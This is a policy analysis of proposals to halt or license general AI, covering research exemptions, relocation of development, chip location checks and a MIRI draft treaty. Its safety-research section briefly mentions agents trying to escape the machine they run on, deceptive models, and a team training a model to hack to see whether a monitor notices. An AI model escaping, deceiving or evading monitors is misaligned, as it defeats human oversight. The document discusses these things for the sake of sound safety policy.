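Scientists can produce more results without studying a wider range of topics. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But together, the papers that used AI covered a range of topics about 4.6% narrower than those that did not.

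The study was observational, so some of the difference may come from who adopts AI. It counted any kind of machine learning as AI, and most of the papers came out before general models could do much research, so the narrowing happened largely with narrow tools. One likely cause is that these tools work best where data are plentiful, which draws researchers to the same well-studied areas. A rule that left scientists with only narrow AI might make the narrowing worse.

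General models also influence which questions researchers work on. The proofs of 2026 mostly answered questions that were already famous, and after the October release, experts rushed to understand hundreds of papers that someone else had chosen to produce. An assistant that can work on any subject could help a scientist with an obscure question for which nobody would build a tool, but so far there is little evidence on whether people use it that way.

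### Safety research

Researchers who study escapes, deception or misuse need models that can escape, deceive or be misused. They can't learn why an agent tries to leave the machine it runs on by studying a chess program, which never does. Small general models are useful, and the experiments on removing knowledge of medicine or virology from a model relied on them, but results from small models may not hold for large ones.

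A permanent ban on stronger models would remove much of the need to study their failures, but under a temporary halt researchers would still have to work out how to make such models safe. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre hopes that AI-powered proof software will let engineers prove properties of complex programs, for example that a person can always shut a system down. The best proof software of 2026 runs on general models, so halting their development could delay the evidence needed to lift the halt.

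The British bill gives safety researchers little protection, because a wider research purpose is no defence and ControlAI's May draft contains no research exemption. Suppose a university team trains a model to hack better to learn whether a monitoring system would notice. The team would have deliberately improved a precursor skill, and its protective aim would not excuse it. The draft's ban on automated AI research covers not only AI systems that design their successors but also those that, with material autonomy, design evaluation methods or test other AI systems. It would therefore apply to an AI that devised its own safety tests without human approval at each stage.

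Government inspectors would have more freedom. They could require a company to give them access to a model and could test it without the company watching. The company could not keep the detailed results, and the government could publish only high-level conclusions. This secrecy would stop developers from training a model to pass the tests, but they might never learn exactly what a fault was, even though they are best placed to fix it.

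A useful research exemption would have to let researchers do more than query a finished model. They need to hold its weights, examine its internals, retrain it, sometimes make it worse on purpose, and run it as an agent with tools on an isolated network. If the exemption covered only existing models, researchers could do most of this without anyone training a stronger one, but they would not learn how the next generation would fail until after the halt ended.

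Companies could easily abuse a broad exemption. OpenAI described its work on Navier–Stokes as an effort "to evaluate" its new model on famous problems. The description was fair, but the evaluation involved thousands of agents and a model more capable than any OpenAI was selling. An exemption for evaluating models would have covered one of the largest AI research projects of the year. A company could also train a stronger model to study its risks, use it internally for months, and apply to sell it once the rules changed.

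Research exemptions can be misused on a large scale, as happened with whaling. The international moratorium on commercial whaling exempted whales killed for research, and Japan used the exemption to kill thousands of whales and sell the meat. In 2014, more than 25 years after Japan began whaling in the Antarctic under research permits, the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme did not qualify because the programme's design and scale were not reasonable for its stated scientific aims.

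Regulators could apply the same test to AI before the work starts, by asking whether an experiment needs a model of that size and that many agents. They could license particular laboratories, as governments already do for dangerous pathogens, and forbid them to use the models for anything else. The people who approve the work should not profit from the model, and researchers should have to publish their findings unless publication would be dangerous. University teams could meet these conditions fairly easily, but a company would find the exemption much harder to exploit because it could not turn the model into a product or use it to write its own code.

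## Would development move to other countries?

A laboratory or company that cannot get a licence in one country may get one in another. If a single country adopted a bounded-operation requirement, companies could train their models abroad, which requires chips, electricity and a building. Researchers or whole companies could emigrate, which requires visas, investors and families willing to move. Companies could also stop selling their assistants in that country, leaving users to find a way around the block. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, an engineer in London can start a training run in Norway without moving there, and a company can stop selling its assistant in Italy even if it has never trained a model there.

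### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is the best-measured case of computing power leaving a country. Miners run specialised machines that make enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and they earn new coins when they succeed. In June 2021 the Chinese government ordered miners in China to stop. China's share of the world's mining had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*.

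*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) uses location data from four mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings. The Bitcoin network's total computing power fell by 38% in June, then rose by 20% over July and August as some Chinese owners set up their machines abroad. By late December it had almost fully recovered, according to *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022). The last column of this table comes from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), an industry estimate that uses a different method.

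| Share of bitcoin mining | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% (reported) | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | About 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

A country's share of mining rises when miners elsewhere switch off, so shares alone exaggerate the move. But American mining itself also grew, from 26 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second in June 2021 to 43 in August and 71 the following January. Kazakhstan gained quickly and then lost ground, because the new machines strained its power supply and the government raised taxes and pursued unregistered miners.

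China's reported mining share of zero was probably never accurate. In September 2021 it jumped to 22.3%, and nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks many miners had kept operating in secret, routing their connections through other countries, and became less careful once they felt safe. In mid-2026, five years into the ban, Philpot put Chinese mining at 115 exahashes per second. Before the ban it was probably about 90 (46% of a network of just under 200). So China may now have more mining power than when mining was legal, although newer machines do much more computation with the same electricity.

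Governments can also break their own bans. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet its mining grew by about a fifth that quarter. Philpot quotes an expert who thinks the state was responsible. A government that stopped companies from training general AI could similarly keep its own military or intelligence project.

### Is AI training as easy to move?

Like cryptocurrency mining, AI training depends on chips and cheap power, but it is much harder to hide. A shed full of mining machines can run on its own with an ordinary internet connection. The chips that train a leading model must exchange data constantly and very fast, so companies usually put tens of thousands of them on one site. The largest sites use about as much electricity as a city, and inspectors can find them from their power supply.

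An AI company could move abroad openly more easily than a bitcoin miner could, because it needs a foreign site for only a few months of training, while a miner has to keep machines running there for as long as the business lasts. The trained model is a file that the company can copy anywhere. If it can rent chips abroad, it does not have to ship its own. Suitable sites are also becoming more common. Philpot reports that publicly listed bitcoin miners have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing, because their land and power connections are now worth more for that than for mining.

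Whether a company can find enough chips abroad depends on which country adopts the rule. Britain has little control over the supply, but the United States has a lot, because American companies design most AI chips and exporting them often requires a government licence. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 35,000 of them would reach the American bill's threshold of 10^25 operations in a little over three days. Companies could easily escape an American rule that still allowed such exports. If the US government refused the licences, they would have to use chips already abroad or Chinese ones.

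A law can also apply based on where developers work rather than where their computers are. The British bill's offences cover only activities in the United Kingdom, but an engineer in London who directs a training run in Norway is arguably acting in London. To avoid such a law, a company would have to move its engineers abroad as well as its computers.

### Would researchers leave?

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which scientists obtain by destroying embryos. Federal money could pay for work on cell lines that already existed but not on new ones. The research remained legal, and scientists could look for other funding. The policy lasted until March 2009.

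In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured the policy's effect on American science by counting, by country, the papers that cited the founding work in stem cell research before and after the policy. For comparison, they did the same for RNA interference, another new area of biology that the policy did not affect. American stem cell research fell 35–40% below the level expected from this comparison. Most of the loss came between 2001 and 2003, and then the field recovered, led by elite universities and by Americans working with foreign partners.

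Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted all 1,847 papers they could find on these cells and reached a more reassuring result. Over the decade, Americans contributed to 34% of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. Both studies found an early lag followed by a recovery, and they differ mainly in how much weight they give the early years. Part of the recovery came from state funding, which totaled $250 million in 2007 alone. California accounted for 30% of the country's papers on these cells. Nearly 30% of American papers had a foreign co-author, and those co-authors came disproportionately from countries with looser rules.

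Few stem cell scientists seem to have emigrated, though many considered moving. *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine 2006) surveyed stem cell scientists and a comparison group from less controversial fields. The stem cell scientists were relatively mobile, especially in states with restrictive laws, and strongly preferred states with permissive laws. Another of Levine's analyses, reported in Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem cell gold rush*, found that they were 5.3 times as likely as other medical researchers to have received a job offer from abroad in the past year. But changes in the law had only a small effect on where people worked. The best-known emigrant, Roger Pedersen, decided to leave San Francisco for Britain before the policy was announced, because he feared what politicians might do.

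The American case is too mild to be a good guide to a bounded-operation requirement. Private companies pay for most AI training, so a limit on public funds would barely affect them, whereas a licence they could not get would stop them. Countries that restricted stem cell research itself are a closer match. Vakili and colleagues grouped ten of these, including Germany, Japan, France and Italy. From 1999 to 2010, the ten countries produced 11% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells, but 28% of those on other stem cells. Some of that gap may reflect scientists who shared the public's objections and would have avoided the work anyway. Still, it suggests that a real prohibition holds down research at home for years while other countries continue.

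AI researchers would also have fewer places to go. A stem cell scientist needs a modest laboratory, which hundreds of universities can provide, but someone who trains leading models needs an employer with billions of dollars' worth of chips, and most such employers are in the United States or China. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive rules helped predict which countries scientists preferred, but that China appealed to scientists based in America mainly if they belonged to the Chinese diaspora. Many AI researchers in America belong to it, so an American ban could send more talent to China than the limits on stem cell research did.

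### What companies say about leaving

Companies have threatened to leave more often than they have left. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, but said within days that it had no plans to leave. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta kept selling its products in the EU. That September, Apple called on the EU to repeal the Digital Markets Act, a competition law it blames for delaying features.

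Legislators should discount a company's threat to leave, because the company loses nothing by making it and may get the rule weakened. But the companies that made such threats were objecting to paperwork, testing and competition rules, which they could meet at some cost. A company that cannot meet a condition has a much better reason to leave.

### When Italy lost ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that the company had no legal basis for training on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. No training moved, because OpenAI had done none in Italy. The case instead shows how users can lose access to a service that they know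 is still available in neighbouring countries.

Many Italian users got around the block on ChatGPT. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found a significant increase in Italian searches for tools that hide a user's location and in the use of Tor, a network that does this. They also compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered.

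A 50% drop is hard to believe, because few programmers can have depended on ChatGPT that heavily four months after its release. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later study by the same economists, covered more than 36,000 users. It found that without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. A longer block would probably do more damage now that programmers give whole projects to agents. Workarounds would also be harder for companies, because their lawyers would not let staff use a banned service through a disguised connection.

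Italy had much less success with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that did not need Italian customers. When the same authority questioned the company in January 2025, it replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered a block and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models and run them.

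### Products that reach Europe late

Since then, companies have delayed several AI products in Europe or kept them out. Apple launched a set of AI features in the United States in October 2024 and on European iPhones the following April. OpenAI's video generator, Sora, reached Europeans in February 2025, nearly three months after Americans. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, although Europeans could use products that others built on the models.

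Most of these delays lasted months, and they had more to do with privacy and competition law than with the AI Act. They are weak evidence about a bounded-operation requirement, though they do show that in each case the company continued development elsewhere as before and withheld the product only from the market with the rule at issue. The delays hurt European users and the company's European sales.

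### Can a large market set rules for everyone?

Large markets can influence development abroad, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. A company that wants to sell in the EU may follow European rules everywhere if making one product is cheaper than making two. The AI Act already applies to any general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer trained it.

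The effect should be strongest for rules about models, because training a separate leading model for one region is very expensive. If the EU required developers to remove virology from the training data, a company might find it cheapest to release the same model everywhere. Rules about products spread less easily. A company can add a filter for European users, or sell them a set of narrow tools, and leave its assistant unchanged elsewhere.

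However, market access can spread a standard only if companies are able to meet it. A company that earns $3 billion a year in profit from a market would comply with a rule that cost it $500 million a year worldwide. If no company could comply at any price, it would lose the $3 billion and continue elsewhere with less money. Italy got its age check because OpenAI could build one in a month, but OpenAI could not have proved that ChatGPT was unable to do anything outside a specified list. A rule that no company can meet therefore works as a de facto ban at home but has little influence abroad.

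A government could go further and refuse to license any product from a company that trains unbounded models anywhere. The company would then risk losing all its business in that market, including its search engine or cloud services. This would be a serious threat coming from the United States or the EU, though it would also invite trade retaliation. It would not affect a developer that has no sales in that market.

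### Aguirre's answer

Advocates of a halt mostly accept that one country cannot achieve it. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre writes that people can generally get around a local prohibition on a technology "by changing location". He therefore distinguishes AI that each country should manage through its own licensing and liability rules from superintelligence, which he wants prohibited everywhere. That prohibition would require at least the United States and China to decide independently that they did not want superintelligence, and then agree on how to check each other. He also does not expect the EU's AI Act to stop development, because it covers deployment in the EU and is weakly enforced against American companies.

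His main tool is control of the chips, since hardware is harder to move across borders than software. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of them, and a few companies design them. Each chip could hold a secret key for signing messages, which would let a regulator check its location. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so if a chip returns a signed reply within ten milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the station that sent the request. Using several stations could narrow down the location. Chips could also be designed to reject connections with chips outside an approved group, or to stop working unless someone regularly renewed their permission.

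These controls would make it much harder to do with AI chips what Chinese miners did with their machines. They would not work on chips that lack the necessary features, including chips from a country that chose to leave them out. Aguirre acknowledges that caps on computing will become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve. He also concedes that the record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they strongly want "isn't great".

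### A draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, describe what an international halt would require. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years. These are rough estimates from late 2025 of the time needed to reach the current frontier, and nobody knows how much longer superintelligence would take.

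Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. It would sort new training runs by size:

| Computing power used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the amount it allows. But people could keep using existing models.

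To enforce the thresholds, members would find the world's AI chips using sales records, electricity use, inspections, informants and their intelligence agencies. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, a single hidden cluster of 16 would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so it could train a small model without permission. It would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP and train a prohibited one.

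Someone could link many small clusters, which is how covert mining survived. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters, on up to 14 groups of eight H100s spread over three continents. Every group was below MIRI's limit. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which would have needed approval under the agreement but was far below the prohibited level of 10^24. Reaching that level this way would take about 17 times as much computing, so inspectors would have more sites to find and more time to find them.

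Better algorithms are a greater threat to the scheme. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to five after one year and to fewer than two after two years to keep the same protection, and inspectors would soon be checking home computers. The agreement therefore also restricts research on general AI. Members would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. According to the draft, this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The treaty would also have to stop researchers from continuing their work with partners abroad, as stem cell researchers did after the limits on their field.

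Countries that did not join could not buy AI chips or the equipment for making them. If one of them worked towards superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. They could then use "other means" to disrupt the work. The draft does not specify these but compares them to past interventions against weapons programmes, some of which were military strikes. Members would get security guarantees and access to computing for permitted uses, so most countries would have good reason to join if both superpowers did.

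The MIRI researchers admit that the agreement would give up America's lead, could expose secrets to inspectors and includes powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also say there is no political will for it yet, and propose starting with smaller steps that build confidence. Their plan is the most complete answer available to the relocation problem, but it works only if the two countries with the most to gain from cheating agree to police it.

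### Enforcement inside China

Treaties of this kind would also be hard to enforce in China against a company that senior officials wanted to succeed, according to people who study Chinese politics. *A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators independent enough to shut down a powerful company, but China's regulators answer to the Communist Party and the ministries.

Local governments in China could obstruct enforcement even if Beijing were sincere. Provincial officials advance their careers through growth and investment, and a leading AI laboratory brings both. Between 2013 and 2017, while Beijing was trying to reduce air pollution, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local industry by under-reporting emissions and switching off monitors. They stopped when Beijing sent its own inspectors. AI inspectors could meet the same resistance. A laboratory might also get around the limit by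 training several models below the threshold and merging them later.

China's incentives to keep an agreement may also change. While it depends on foreign chips, it could lose access to them by breaking the agreement. Once it can make enough good chips itself, export controls will be a much weaker punishment. The same worry applies to the United States, which is already in that position.

An agreement is still possible. Chinese nuclear regulators also work within Party-led ministries, yet the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Chinese facilities alongside them, and this has worked fairly well. This suggests that a treaty should require competence and outside verification, which China has accepted before, rather than a kind of independence that its political system does not offer. MIRI's draft is better than ControlAI's plan in this respect because, under it, each superpower would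 check the other by its own means without having to trust either one's regulator.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

In late 2026 the two governments were discussing AI but were far from such a treaty. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to China's account, AI should be "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

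Both governments now acknowledge the danger more openly than a year earlier. An incident channel could also become one of the small first steps that MIRI's researchers recommend. But none of these statements commits either country to limit training or admit inspectors, and later that November Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".
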